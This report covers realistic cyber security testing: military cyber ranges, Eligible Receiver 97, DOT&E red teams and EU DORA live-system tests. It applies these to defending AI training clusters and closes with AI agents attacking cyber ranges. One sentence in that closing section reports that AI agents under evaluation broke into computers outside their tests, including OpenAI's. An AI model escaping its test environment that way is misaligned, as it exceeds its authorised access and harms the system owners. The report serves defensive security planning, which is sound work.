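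Where Meta cannot make a separate copy, it limits test traffic to a few live machines and monitors them. The monitors typically stop a test one or two minutes after they first detect a problem, which is too late if a single request can disable a machine. An AI developer could use the same precautions on a replica that shares storage or a scheduler with its live cluster.

Replayed traffic can give tests of detection realistic background activity, but it can't supply staff who don't know that a test is under way. This is one reason European banks test their live systems.

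## US military cyber ranges and tests on operational networks

The US military stages attacks on its own computers. Testers can release real malware on cyber ranges, and red teams break into operational networks, the live networks that commanders use. The Pentagon's test office has reported on both for years, and the Pentagon has written rules on when a replica may replace the real system.

### How the National Cyber Range runs a test

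DARPA, the agency behind the Plum Island exercises, developed the National Cyber Range between 2009 and 2012, then handed it to the Test Resource Management Center, a Pentagon office responsible for test facilities. *Test & Evaluation Lessons Learned at the National Cyber Range* (Tamburello, 2016) lists the hard problems DARPA had to solve: keeping tests at different levels of secrecy apart, copying complex networks quickly, automating the work and cleaning the equipment afterwards.

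The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range* describes how staff prepare a test. The range's test directors first meet the customer to agree on the network they need, and write a test specification. Staff then set aside part of the range's hardware, configure it to match the specification, and connect any equipment the customer has brought. They can treat this equipment as a "black box", without knowing how it works inside.

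The range can run up to four tests at once, each isolated from the others. This isolation lets testers use malware without restrictions. Isolated networks have no connection to the real internet, so staff can build an imitation with its own web and email servers. They put wireless devices in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals.

When the network is ready, it goes "range hot" and the attack can begin. Sensors record the data the customer has asked for, and the customer decides who else may see it. Afterwards, staff write a report and sanitise every machine, removing all traces of the network and the data so that a later test at a different classification level can use the machines.

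As of October 2016, the range could represent up to 40,000 nodes. That is enough for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, which would have 12,500 machines at eight accelerators each. But a range node may be only a virtual machine, which can reproduce a server's accounts and software but not its accelerators' firmware or the speed of the cluster's internal network.

### Lessons in range design

Hwang and Bush based *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges* (2015) on their work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and on a trial that connected a range to a military exercise. They recommend using a range when testers can't get reliable access to the real system, when the possible damage would be unacceptable, or when the system is too complex to measure properly.

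Much of Hwang and Bush's advice aims to make tests repeatable. Testers should record every input, setting and event so they can trace and reproduce surprising results. Software should set up the network, run the scenario and collect the data, because people forget steps. A quick trial beforehand can catch simple mistakes, such as unsynchronized clocks. Hwang and Bush think a week of preparation is worthwhile if it saves a few hours during the event.

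They also want adjustable fidelity, because high fidelity is expensive and not every part of a network needs it. In 2015, every part of a range tended to be built to the standard that the most demanding part required. A developer testing its scheduler could save money by copying the scheduler exactly and using crude stand-ins for most of the compute nodes. The same choice between exact and crude copies applies to the traffic that makes a range look busy.

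| Source of traffic | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stub | Sends a fixed reply to every request | Resembles no real user |
| Fuzzer | Sends many random messages in the correct format | Finds faults but doesn't imitate normal work |
| Simulator | Follows a model of how people or systems behave | Expensive to build and check |
| Replayer | Repeats recorded traffic | Cannot react to anything that happens in the test |

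A replayer can't react to changes, which matters most when defenders take part. If they lock a suspicious account, a real user would call the help desk, but the recording continues unchanged.

Measurements become less reliable as a red team advances, because the team may disable or overload the machines that produce them. A processor monitor, for example, could misbehave once the processor is fully loaded. To measure an attack that aims to shut down a service, Hwang and Bush would regularly check whether the service still responds.

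They also recommend a separate network for controlling the test and copying data, so that this traffic doesn't affect the results. The red team has to stay off that network, because a route through it would be a weakness that exists only because of the test.

### What Eligible Receiver attacked in 1997

Eligible Receiver 97, held from 9 to 13 June 1997, was the first large exercise to test how the US military would respond to an attack on its information systems. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) acted as hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. The attack on the power grid was simulated, although people often cite the exercise as proof that hackers could have switched off American cities.

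*Exercise Eligible Receiver 97*, a set of Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing slides, labels the exercise's first phase "Simulated" and its second "Actual". The first phase simulated attacks on power systems and emergency telephone lines, although the planners based these on weaknesses they had assessed in real systems. In the second, the red team attacked military computers and broke into many of them.

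Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* agrees, describing the first phase as a tabletop game that supplied events for the real intrusion into Pacific Command's computers. But the Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack* reports that the team secretly penetrated computers controlling the grid in Los Angeles, Washington and other cities. The slides are better evidence because they come from the organisation that directed the exercise. The newspaper's account also fits poorly with the rules it reports, which allowed the team to target only unclassified government computers.

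| Part of the exercise | Events | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Power grids and emergency telephone lines | Coordinated attacks in several US regions | Simulated, using assessed weaknesses |
| Military computers | Intrusions into many systems; plans to deny service and change or remove data | Real intrusions |
| Physical attacks | A hijacked ship and hostages at satellite tracking sites | Role play or fiction |

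The physical attacks became public only in 2018, and it is less clear whether they were really carried out. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) says that participants playing North Korean special forces really seized a ship at sea, but also describes the content of the briefing on the hijacking as "entirely fictional events".

The attack on military computers was severe by the standards of later tests. The plan included interrupting email, disrupting telephones and changing data. The slides don't show how far the team carried out each part, but according to a video made after the exercise, the attack significantly affected commanders' ability to control their forces. The team used ordinary equipment and hacking tools that anyone could obtain. One of its leaders estimated that it used only about 30% of what it could have.

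In February 1998, soon after the exercise, intruders broke into military computers across the United States through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. The military could not tell who they were and feared a link to its planned operations in the Gulf. The intruders turned out to include two 16-year-olds in California. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the incident confirmed what the exercise had shown about poor detection, warning and coordination. The incident did not test the claim about the power grid.

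That claim may still have been right, but a test that assumes a blackout from the start can show only how officials respond to it. To learn whether hackers could cause a blackout, someone had to attack a real grid or a replica, as DARPA later did on Plum Island.

### What commanders allowed by 2016

In 2003, Congress ordered annual security assessments of military commands. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent test office, has carried them out since, usually by sending red teams to training exercises. Early teams worked under extensive restrictions. In 2011, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered every command to test its critical missions against realistic attacks within three years. After that, commanders expected red teams at their exercises, but they kept the attacks very limited because they did not regard cyber defence as something to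 practise.

DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of its report for fiscal 2016, found fewer restrictions than before, but commanders still seldom allowed fully representative attacks or complete tests of protection, detection and response. They had some good reasons. An exercise brings together large forces for a limited time, and a red team that disables the network on the first day could ruin the rest of the training. DOT&E accepted the caution where people's safety was at risk, but complained that troops were training in "a relatively benign cyber environment".

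DOT&E suggested that ranges might be the only acceptable place for a red team to do everything an advanced state attacker could, but the military didn't have enough of them. Its main environment for secret work consisted of four separate ranges, and DOT&E doubted that they could meet the expected demand from training, exercises and new weapons.

Even in limited attacks on operational networks, red teams imitating a moderately skilled or weaker attacker routinely got in and stayed undetected for long periods. Once inside, they often used stolen credentials and the network's own administrative tools. Most defenders could not distinguish this from legitimate work, because nothing the team used was forbidden. Most of the networks and systems that DOT&E assessed met the main security requirements, so they would have passed a checklist review.

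Defences against less skilled attackers had improved, and for the first time some programmes and networks had held off red teams with limited capabilities. DOT&E credited a cycle in which testers find a flaw, help the command fix it and return to check that the fix works. Because the return check is easy to skip, an AI developer that pays for a red team could reasonably include it in the contract.

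The same report directly compares laboratory and realistic tests, although the tools tested were offensive. Commanders had asked DOT&E to examine several tools that had been tested only in their developers' laboratories. When testers used them from start to finish against a thinking opponent, the results "differed greatly" from the laboratory results and exposed problems that the developers could then fix. DOT&E doesn't say how many tools it tested or how large the differences were. It does say that the tests were quick and cheap, which weakens the usual argument against running them.

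### Red teams that stay for months

From 2013, DOT&E worked with Pacific Command, and later Northern Command, on a Persistent Cyber Opposing Force. It used the military's existing red teams to imitate a state's hackers, keeping them on a network throughout the year instead of only during exercises. DOT&E reports that these teams found serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of short exercises had missed, and that the commands quickly dealt with them.

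One advantage of a long stay is that some weaknesses are open only occasionally. Suppose, for illustration, that a contractor's maintenance connection is exposed for two weeks each year. A one-week exercise at a random time has a 2 in 52 chance of coinciding with it. Over ten annual exercises, the chance of at least one coincidence is

1 − (50/52)¹⁰ ≈ 32%

A team that is always present has the opportunity every year, but it still has to notice the connection. It can also move slowly enough to avoid raising alerts, while a team with one week may have to take risks or ask to be given access.

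It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the extra time alone. The persistent teams also had standing agreements with each command that permitted more realistic attacks, and DOT&E describes the earlier exercises as both shorter and less realistic. DOT&E gives no public count of the flaws, and it was praising a programme it had created. The result is believable, especially as it fits what the teams found about undetected intruders, but it doesn't show that lengthening an ordinary penetration test would give a developer the same benefit.

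Long tests also require military red teams, which are scarce. By 2016, demand for these teams had more than doubled while private companies were hiring away their members. The shortage delayed some tests and left the remaining testers too busy to learn new techniques. DOT&E considered the persistent teams a more efficient use of testers, perhaps because a team that already knows a network doesn't have to start again for every exercise.

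### The current rules for a realistic test

The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (December 2024) replaced several older memoranda on testing. It covers physical, electronic and cyber attacks, and calls for both cooperative and adversarial tests. In cooperative tests, such as penetration tests, testers can work openly with the people who run a system to find its flaws. In adversarial tests, they behave like an enemy.

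The military repeats cooperative tests for each major decision about buying a system. Whether it repeats adversarial tests depends on how it is acquiring the system. It makes sense to run cooperative tests first because defenders learn little when an expert red team gets in through an obvious flaw.

An operational test must use trained operators, including cyber defenders, in a representative environment. The testers evaluate whether these people can:

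- detect an attack and keep it from succeeding
- limit its effect on the mission
- recover during the mission and afterwards

Tamburello gave similar advice to the National Cyber Range's customers and told them to bring the military's cyber teams to their tests. A developer could bring its own analysts to a range, with the alerts and instructions they use at work, instead of relying on the range's staff to play defenders.

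Before testing a system, the people in charge of it assess which attacks would most endanger its mission. A common method is the cyber table top, a discussion in which some participants plan attacks and others consider their effects. Tamburello explains that it sorts threats into those that need a test, those that need more analysis and those too minor to test. The method is cheap and a sensible way to decide how to use expensive time on a range. The Department of War's *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) is the second revision in five months. The first, in October 2025, aligned the method with a new guidebook for tests during development.

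The 2024 rules also require a plan for testing a system again once it is in use, as the system and the threats change. DOT&E noted in 2016 that the military had no established way of doing this, even though putting a system into service can change its security, a form of configuration drift.

### When a replica may replace the real system

A second manual, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers any physical or digital representation that supplies official test results in place of required data from the real system. Its examples include digital twins and integration laboratories but not cyber ranges, though the definition is broad enough to include a range used in this way.

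The manual allows such a replacement when scale, safety concerns or another constraint that the testers can defend prevents a live test from creating the necessary scenario, and it doesn't list convenience as a reason. A developer could meet this standard for an attack that wipes all its checkpoint storage, but would struggle to justify using only a replica to test whether analysts notice a strange login.

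Someone then has to accredit the replica, which means formally finding that it is realistic enough for a stated use. The accreditation that the National Cyber Range holds from the Defense Intelligence Agency concerns its handling of secret information, not how closely it can copy a particular network.

| Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Plan how to compare the replica with the real system | The manager of the replica |
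| Set the standard it has to meet, then accredit it | The operational test agency, which also runs the test |
| Approve the overall modelling strategy for the most closely watched programmes | DOT&E |
| Allow one of those programmes to use a replica before accreditation | DOT&E, by waiver |

This arrangement is important because someone other than the people who built the replica decides whether it is good enough. An AI developer has no equivalent of DOT&E, but it could have its red team or an outside evaluator set the standard before the engineers start building.

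Accreditation covers one intended use under stated conditions. If testers want to use the same replica for something else, the accrediting body has to review it again. For example, a replica might be realistic enough to show whether a stolen credential opens the checkpoint storage, but not to measure how long a terabyte takes to copy.

### How much evidence accreditation needs

The manual requires testers to compare the replica's results with data from the real system under matching conditions, and they cannot reuse the data they built the replica from. A range built from a cluster's configuration files will match those files even if the cluster itself no longer does, so engineers would need new data from the cluster.

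Testers also have to decide in advance how much data is enough. The earlier example of an attack with eight conditions needed each one to match with probability 0.994 for all eight to match 95% of the time. If the developer picks n conditions at random and finds no differences, it can be 95% confident that at least a fraction p of all conditions match when

pⁿ ≤ 0.05

This requires 498 comparisons for p = 0.994 and 59 for p = 0.95. A script could compare 498 permissions in minutes, but testing 498 human responses would be impractical. The calculation also assumes that the developer samples from all the conditions that matter to an attacker, including any that its engineers have forgotten.

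The manual separates random errors, which shrink as testers repeat a measurement, from systematic ones, which don't. Suppose recovery on a range takes five hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour. After 16 trials, the uncertainty in the average is about 15 minutes, and after 64 it is less than eight. If the live cluster has much slower storage than the range, all 64 trials underestimate the live cluster's recovery time by the same amount, and only a measurement on the live storage would reveal the error.

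Where no data from the real system exist, testers can check a range using physical laws, expert review or separate tests of each part and its connections. They must describe the limits of the result, and in some cases the lack of data prevents accreditation. This is a problem for the most destructive attacks, which are run on a range because nobody will allow them on the real network. Testers can compare the range's logins, permissions and copying speeds with the real ones, but for its behaviour after a wipe of the entire network, they have to rely on tests of the parts.

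### Reporting granted access and simulated events

Exercises often link a live network to imaginary events, usually by white carding, in which a person watches what happens in one place and asks someone to simulate the effect in another. For example, if a red team destroys a copy of a server on a range, an organiser might tell the live network's operators to act as if the real server had failed. In 2015, Hwang and Bush knew of no technology that could transfer such effects automatically while keeping the attack itself on the range.

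White cards save time and prevent damage, but they also hide assumptions. The organiser may announce a failure sooner than the operators would have noticed it, or describe it more clearly than it would have appeared on their screens. Giving a red team access has a similar effect. Hwang and Bush suggest granting it in measured amounts, such as an account with extra privileges or a back door that organisers can switch on and off. Organisers can then test a skilled attacker's later steps even if the available team could not have managed the first one.

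The record of a test should therefore include the organisers' decisions. Hwang and Bush call for a time-stamped log of the coordinator's choices, because without one analysts can't tell valid data from data produced by a run that somebody interrupted or repaired. The Pentagon's manual requires reports on replicas to state each replica's assumptions, limits and uncertainty, and the live data used to check it. A developer testing a training cluster could keep such a log and report these details for each step of the attack.

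| Step | How it happened | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Log in as an engineer | The developer granted the account | Nothing about whether an outsider could have stolen it |
| Gain control of the scheduler | The red team achieved it on the live cluster | A real route from that account to the scheduler |
| Delete the checkpoints | An organiser announced it with a white card | How staff respond, but not whether the deletion would have worked |
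| Restore the storage | Staff did it on a range | Whether the procedure works, and roughly how long it takes |

A summary that reported only "the red team deleted the checkpoints" would repeat the confusion over Eligible Receiver. A reader could take that statement as proof of a flaw in the storage system that nobody had tested.

### Networks the military still lacked in 2025

DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from its report for fiscal 2025, shows that to test offensive tools, the military's ranges still need networks that resemble those of its targets, as well as people and systems to represent the enemy. The targets' networks are particularly hard to copy because their owners don't cooperate. An AI developer can copy its own network much more easily because it can read its own configuration files.

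A second gap is in testing the systems that the military's own cyber operators use to watch networks and issue orders. DOT&E wants ranges for this that carry neutral as well as malicious traffic. On a range that carries only attacks, every unusual connection is hostile, so operators can't mistake neutral traffic for an attack and detection looks easier than it is.

DOT&E also suggests that the military could test digital copies of these operators' systems while the originals stay in service. This would also appeal to AI developers, since a cluster in the middle of a training run is just as hard to spare. But DOT&E presents this as something to consider, and gives no example or results. The copies would need accreditation before their results could replace required live data, and someone would have to keep them up to date.

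The shortage of testers has also persisted. DOT&E asks for more red team members and for expertise in cloud systems and AI, and it plans to study the effects of recent staff cuts. A better range would not solve this problem. Automation can rebuild a network overnight, but range tests and live tests both still need skilled people to design realistic attacks and interpret the results.

### What each place forbids

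Testers may do almost anything on a cyber range, but a range lacks the organisation that would rely on a real network. If a defender shuts down the wrong server, for example, no colleague's work suffers. Tests on an operational network involve the real organisation, but commanders usually bar the most harmful attacks.

| What the test needs | Range | Operational network |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted malware or deletion of data | Allowed | Seldom allowed |
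| Years of accumulated settings and accounts | Missing unless copied | Present |
| Defenders doing their normal work | Missing, though real staff can visit | Present |
| An intruder who stays for months | Possible, but with little real activity to hide in | Possible under a standing agreement |
| Several attempts from the same starting point | Easy after a reset | Difficult, because the network and its staff change |
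| Recovery after severe damage | Possible to practise | Usually simulated |

Despite the restrictions, operational tests showed that red teams could enter military networks and remain unnoticed, because stealing credentials and watching quietly do little damage. But the restrictions kept the tests from showing whether a command would keep working after an enemy destroyed its servers. DOT&E wanted commanders to test this in "fight-through" events, held on a network or a realistic range, in which forces continue a mission under attack.

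An organisation can combine the two by letting the red team work on the live network until its next step would cause harm, then moving to a range. Suppose defenders of a live training cluster take nine hours to notice a red team that is able to alter the model's weights, and staff then need five hours on a range to restore clean weights and restart. Adding the two times gives an estimate that a real attack of this kind would waste at least 14 hours of training, or $13.3 million for 100,000 accelerators at the B200 price used earlier.

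The results of the live test and the range exercise can be combined only if the intruder starts on the range with exactly the access gained on the live network. An account that could alter the current weights might not be able to touch the backups. If the organisers gave the intruder full administrator rights, they would be testing recovery from a worse attack than the red team had shown to be possible. The nine-hour figure also depends on the defenders having had no warning, so the live test has to come first or involve staff who did not take part in the range exercise.

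## European banks tested on live production systems

European Union law requires large banks and some other financial firms to let testers attack the systems that serve their customers. Each attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the firm's defenders don't know it is a test. Testers may not deliberately interrupt an important service, so these tests are much better for assessing intrusion and detection than recovery.

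### Why the law specifies live systems

The requirement comes from the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554. DORA calls the exercise a threat-led penetration test, although it is a red team exercise. The legal definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, describes a controlled test of a firm's critical live production systems, in which testers imitate attackers who pose a genuine threat.

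Most financial firms must also test every system behind an important function at least once a year, but they can do this with scans, code reviews or ordinary penetration tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, explains that an ordinary penetration test often examines one system in isolation, while a real attacker can combine weaknesses in a firm's staff, procedures and technology. Engineers can copy the technology to a replica, but not how staff behave on a normal day. According to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024), CBEST, the British counterpart, uses live systems to assess detection and response for the sake of accuracy.

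Regulators had years of practice with such tests before DORA. Britain launched CBEST in 2014. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) reports that Dutch institutions adopted a similar scheme, Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming (TIBER), in February 2016, and that a common European framework, TIBER-EU, followed in May 2018. The European Central Bank (ECB) has since revised TIBER-EU to match DORA, as it announced in *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025).

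### Which firms must take part

The European Commission's rules cover banks that regulators class as systemically important, worldwide or within a country. They also cover clearing houses, securities depositories, leading exchanges, the largest insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years. The responsible authority can excuse a firm if its importance and risks don't justify a test, and it can add others, such as crypto companies.

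DORA limits these tests to firms whose IT is mature enough to go through one. Each of these firms needs a test at least every three years, unless the authority sets a different interval. The ECB is the authority for the most significant banks and published its own guide in November 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*, 2025). National authorities handle other firms. In Finland, for example, the central bank supplies the managers who oversee every test (Buuri, *DORA and threat lead penetration testing*, 2026).

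### From notification to attack plan

When the ECB tells a large bank that it is due for a test, the bank has three months to name a leader, choose a code name and submit a project plan. It then sets up a control team, a small group that runs the test and keeps it secret. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the team's members should be senior enough to make decisions about risk. They should also have access to the top of the chain through which staff report security incidents, so that the team learns quickly if somebody notices the testers. Apart from the control team, only the management board, the authority and the outside companies involved normally know about the test.

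Within six months of the notification, the management board must approve a list of targets. The ECB suggests testing at most ten important functions and setting at least one "flag" for each system behind them. A flag is a goal for the testers, such as gaining the ability to approve a payment. They can enter through any part of the bank's network to reach it.

An outside intelligence company then typically spends about four weeks gathering what a real attacker could find, including leaked passwords, vulnerable software, revealing posts by employees and ways into the buildings. It uses these findings to propose scenarios based on likely attackers, and the leader of the control team selects at least three. The scenarios must include theft of information, tampering with data and disruption of a service. One may involve a speculative future threat.

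The testers turn these scenarios into a detailed plan that lists the methods they may and may not use. The control team and the authority must both approve the plan before the attack starts.

| Stage | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months | An approved list of targets |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 weeks | At least three attack scenarios |
| Attack plan | 2–3 weeks | Methods, limits and planned granted access |
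| Attack | At least 12 weeks | Flags reached or missed |
| Reports and joint exercises | Up to 10 weeks | A shared account of the attack and the response |
| Summary and repair plan | Up to 8 weeks after the authority has checked the reports | Fixes, with people responsible for them |

If the bank uses all the time allowed and the attack lasts only 12 weeks, the process takes more than 60 weeks, not counting the authority's reviews.

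### Twelve weeks of attack

The testers break in, move through the network towards their flags and then withdraw. If one method fails, they can look for another. They report to the control team and the authority's test managers at least once a week, and the ECB also recommends daily contact.

A long attack phase also makes testers more likely to find temporary weaknesses, such as the contractor's connection in the earlier example, which was exposed for two weeks each year. If those weeks are consecutive, a 12-week test at a random time has a 25% chance (13 in 52) of overlapping with them, compared with about 4% (2 in 52) for a one-week test.

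Criminals and foreign states can take even longer, and they don't have to obey the law. To compensate, the control team can give the testers access or information, which the rules call a leg-up. The test managers must agree to any leg-up that isn't in the approved plan. The ECB rules out giving testers direct access to a flag or switching off a security control for them.

The testers' final report must list every leg-up. Each leg-up is useful evidence because it shows that a skilled team could not get past a particular defence in the time available.

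### Detection, suspension and clean-up

Defenders who spot the testers will treat them as criminals, so the control team has to limit the response. For instance, it may need to stop the defenders from calling the police or warning other banks. It also proposes a way to continue the test in secret, which the test managers must approve. If the test can't continue otherwise, testers and defenders may work together. In one such method, called catch-and-release, the testers resume each time the defenders catch them.

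The ECB allows the control team to halt a test at any time if it damages or might damage a system. The team's leader may also suspend a test if somebody discovers a real intruder. The European Commission requires the control team to consider the harm that defenders as well as testers could do.

Before the attack, the bank should check that it can restore the target systems from backups. External testers need insurance and at least five earlier assignments between them, and their manager needs at least five years' experience. The bank can make an exception if it can't find qualified testers, but it has to reduce the resulting risks and record how it did so.

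After the test, the testers must remove backdoors and other malware, shut down their remote-control software and securely delete stolen passwords. They need a procedure for backups that may contain their tools, because restoring one could reinstall a backdoor. The ECB prefers to delay this clean-up until testers and defenders have reviewed the attack together. That may make the review more useful, but it could leave a way in for a real intruder. An AI developer would probably do better to disable the backdoors immediately and rely on detailed logs for the review.

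### The replay and the authority's decision

When the attack phase ends, the leader of the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The defenders then write their own, matching entries in their logs to each step of the attack.

Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the testers and the bank's defenders go through it together. This replay can show why a step succeeded. For example, the software may have raised no alert, an analyst may have dismissed the alert, or the analyst may have understood it but lacked the authority to disconnect a server. Each of these failures needs a different remedy. In a further joint exercise, the two sides explore attacks that the testers had no time to try, sometimes on the live systems.

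The bank must then send the authority a summary and a plan to fix each weakness. If the test followed the rules, the authority issues an attestation, which lets authorities in other countries recognise the test. A test manager can refuse to recognise a test if somebody has compromised its quality, safety or secrecy.

The tests have no pass or fail result. A bank can receive an attestation even if its defenders noticed nothing for 12 weeks, and the European Union's regulation states that authorities don't endorse a firm's security by issuing one. The European Commission also encourages authorities to keep test managers out of the bank's ordinary supervision during the test, which probably makes it easier for the bank to be open about its weaknesses.

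### What secrecy adds

The Commission requires secrecy because security staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual. In Britain, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments from that year. The table below combines some of its findings with those from 2024 to show what live tests can reveal. The right-hand column is inference, because the Bank doesn't compare live tests with other kinds.

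| Finding | How an announced test or a replica could hide it |
|---|---|
| Helpdesk staff made few or no checks on who was contacting them | Staff who expect a test are more careful |
| Employees stored passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders | A replica may not include those files |
| Poorly tuned monitoring missed attacks and outgoing data | Engineers could adjust it before an announced test |
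| Defenders noticed testers but failed to contain them | Managers could put their best people on duty |
| Intruders could read messages about the response to them | A replica may lack the email and chat systems that defenders use |

Some of the other findings don't depend on secrecy. A scan can find an unpatched server whether or not anyone expects the scan, and a review of permissions can identify people with too much access.

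The Bank also found firms that had not properly separated their development systems from their live ones. A replica or staging environment that is poorly protected and still connected to the live system can give attackers a way in. The ECB allows banks to include test systems in the scope of an attack.

The 2025 summary counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. It omits how many attempts failed and how many the defenders noticed, so the figure can't show how good the defenders were. The Bank also doesn't say how many firms had each weakness.

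The same summary suggests that firms may assess themselves too generously. They scored above their targets in every area of threat intelligence, which the Bank took as a sign of well-established processes for detecting threats, but testers exploited poorly tuned monitoring at some of these firms. The two results measure different things and don't directly contradict each other, but a developer should not rely on a questionnaire to learn whether its analysts would notice an intruder.

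Authorities that use TIBER-EU can pass anonymised lessons to a knowledge centre at the ECB. There seems to be no public European summary as detailed as the Bank's, and no public comparison of how the same defenders perform with and without warning. The case for secrecy therefore rests on regulators' experience and common sense. It is still strong, because an announced test can't show whether a helpdesk employee would challenge an impostor on an ordinary day.

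### How often do these tests disrupt a bank?

The Commission warns that a test could crash systems, block services, damage critical live systems, or lose, change or disclose data. The ECB's framework describes the same dangers without giving figures, and no authority seems to publish how often they occur.

Regulators' continued support is weak evidence that serious accidents are rare. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Testing with ethical hackers continues in the financial sector* (2021) reports that Denmark decided to continue its tests because of good experiences since January 2019. A test that stopped payments nationwide would also be hard to hide. But a bank could easily keep quiet about a short outage in one department, and authorities have an interest in presenting their programmes as safe.

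Even a good record over one year would not prove much. If, hypothetically, none of the 13 British assessments in 2025 caused a disruption, the true rate of disruption could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. It would take 299 tests without a disruption to show that the rate was below 1%.

### Damage the testers may not do

The European Commission bars testers from intentionally compromising the continuity of an important function, destroying equipment without permission, changing data or systems in an uncontrolled way, or attacking systems outside the agreed scope. The ECB also bars blackmail, threats and bribery.

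A scenario about disruption therefore has to stop once the testers have shown that they could cause it. They might gain the administrator rights needed to shut down a payment system, but they can't shut it down to see whether the bank recovers. They can imitate a corrupt employee by starting from an employee's account, but they can't find out whether anyone would accept a bribe.

The control team's interventions also limit what people can learn from a test. If the team stops the bank from calling the police, nobody finds out how well the bank would have worked with them. The team is more likely to step in the closer a response gets to affecting customers or other firms.

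Banks practise for severe damage in separate exercises. In 2024, 109 banks took part in a stress test that assumed a fictitious attack had defeated all preventive measures, and 28 of them underwent more extensive testing (ECB, 2024). The ECB found that the banks had response and recovery plans but that there were areas to improve. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Strengthened preparedness for cyberattacks* (2026) describes a Danish exercise in which participants first discussed a fictional disruption with time to plan, then responded to a simulated crisis in real time.

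### What AI developers could copy

An AI developer could easily copy the control team. Its members could include someone who can pause the training run, someone who receives the most serious security alerts and a senior manager who can accept risks on the company's behalf. The team could step in if the defenders were about to revoke a credential that the training run needs.

Flags would also work well on a training cluster. They let testers prove they could take a harmful step without having to take it, and the developer can try that step on a replica.

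| Attacker's goal | Flag on the live cluster | What to try on a replica |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the model | Copy a marker file out of the checkpoint storage | Copying a full-sized fake checkpoint |
| Tamper with the model | Change a decoy file that has the same permissions as the training data | Altering real data and finding the change |
| Disrupt the run | Gain the right to delete jobs and checkpoints, without using it | Deleting them, then restoring the system |

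The timetable needs more adjustment. A 12-week attack would last almost as long as a 90-day training run, so it won't fit between runs. Testers could work quietly during the run and save risky steps for planned stops. Three years between tests would also be too long, because a developer may replace its accelerators, access systems and most valuable models well before then. A yearly test, with another after each major change to the cluster, would be more useful.

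A payment system failure at a bank immediately harms customers and other banks. Large training runs already stop often, so an AI developer can reasonably accept a higher risk of a short interruption than a bank can, but it should be much stricter about anything that could expose the weights or corrupt the training data.

Developers would also need substitutes for three things that banks already have. One is an authority that can insist on a test, reject a scope that is too narrow and follow up on repairs. DORA makes banks test under supervision, and the Commission requires them to explain why they left out any important function. A developer could give an outside evaluator the right to approve the scope and refuse an attestation, but the developer could still end the arrangement if it disliked the results.

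Finding experienced testers is another problem, because few can have completed five assignments on large training clusters. A developer could pair a team that has tested banks with engineers who understand schedulers and accelerators, and have them practise on a replica first. These engineers should not also be defending the cluster, because defenders are not meant to know about the test. The ECB points out that a firm's own testers have an unrealistic advantage because they know what its monitoring can detect, and DORA doesn't allow the most significant banks to use their own testers.

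Finally, banks have recovery plans that regulators examine, even if those plans are imperfect. Developers regularly restart training after hardware failures, but this does little to prepare them for an intruder who may have altered the checkpoints. Before a live test, a developer should at least restore a checkpoint and the scheduler from backups and confirm that both work.

A developer that rents its cluster also needs the owner's permission to test it. The European Union expects contracts for technology that supports important financial functions to require the supplier to cooperate with these tests. If a test could harm a supplier's other customers, several financial firms can arrange a joint test, and the supplier can hire the testers directly. An AI developer would do best to negotiate similar terms before it signs the lease, while it still has some bargaining power.

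## AI agents tested in cyber ranges and on a live university network

Skilled testers are scarce, and few of them know training clusters. AI agents could do part of their work. An agent is an AI model connected to software tools. It can work for hours without help, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. Researchers have measured how well agents attack simulated company networks on cyber ranges, and one group tested them on a university network that people were using. In 2026, agents under evaluation broke into computers outside the tests, including some of OpenAI's own.

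### A company network with no planted way in

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, builds cyber ranges to measure what agents can do. Its earlier ranges were small company networks without defenders, and agents started with a foothold inside the network. The designers arranged the vulnerabilities in a chain, so they knew an attack could succeed. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of these ranges, The Last Ones. A later version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

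In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes it as a company network whose designers had considered the likely threats, reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised on AISI's harder ranges. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and took experts five months to build, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

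OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy on all 12 attempts, without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

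### How far the result applies to real companies

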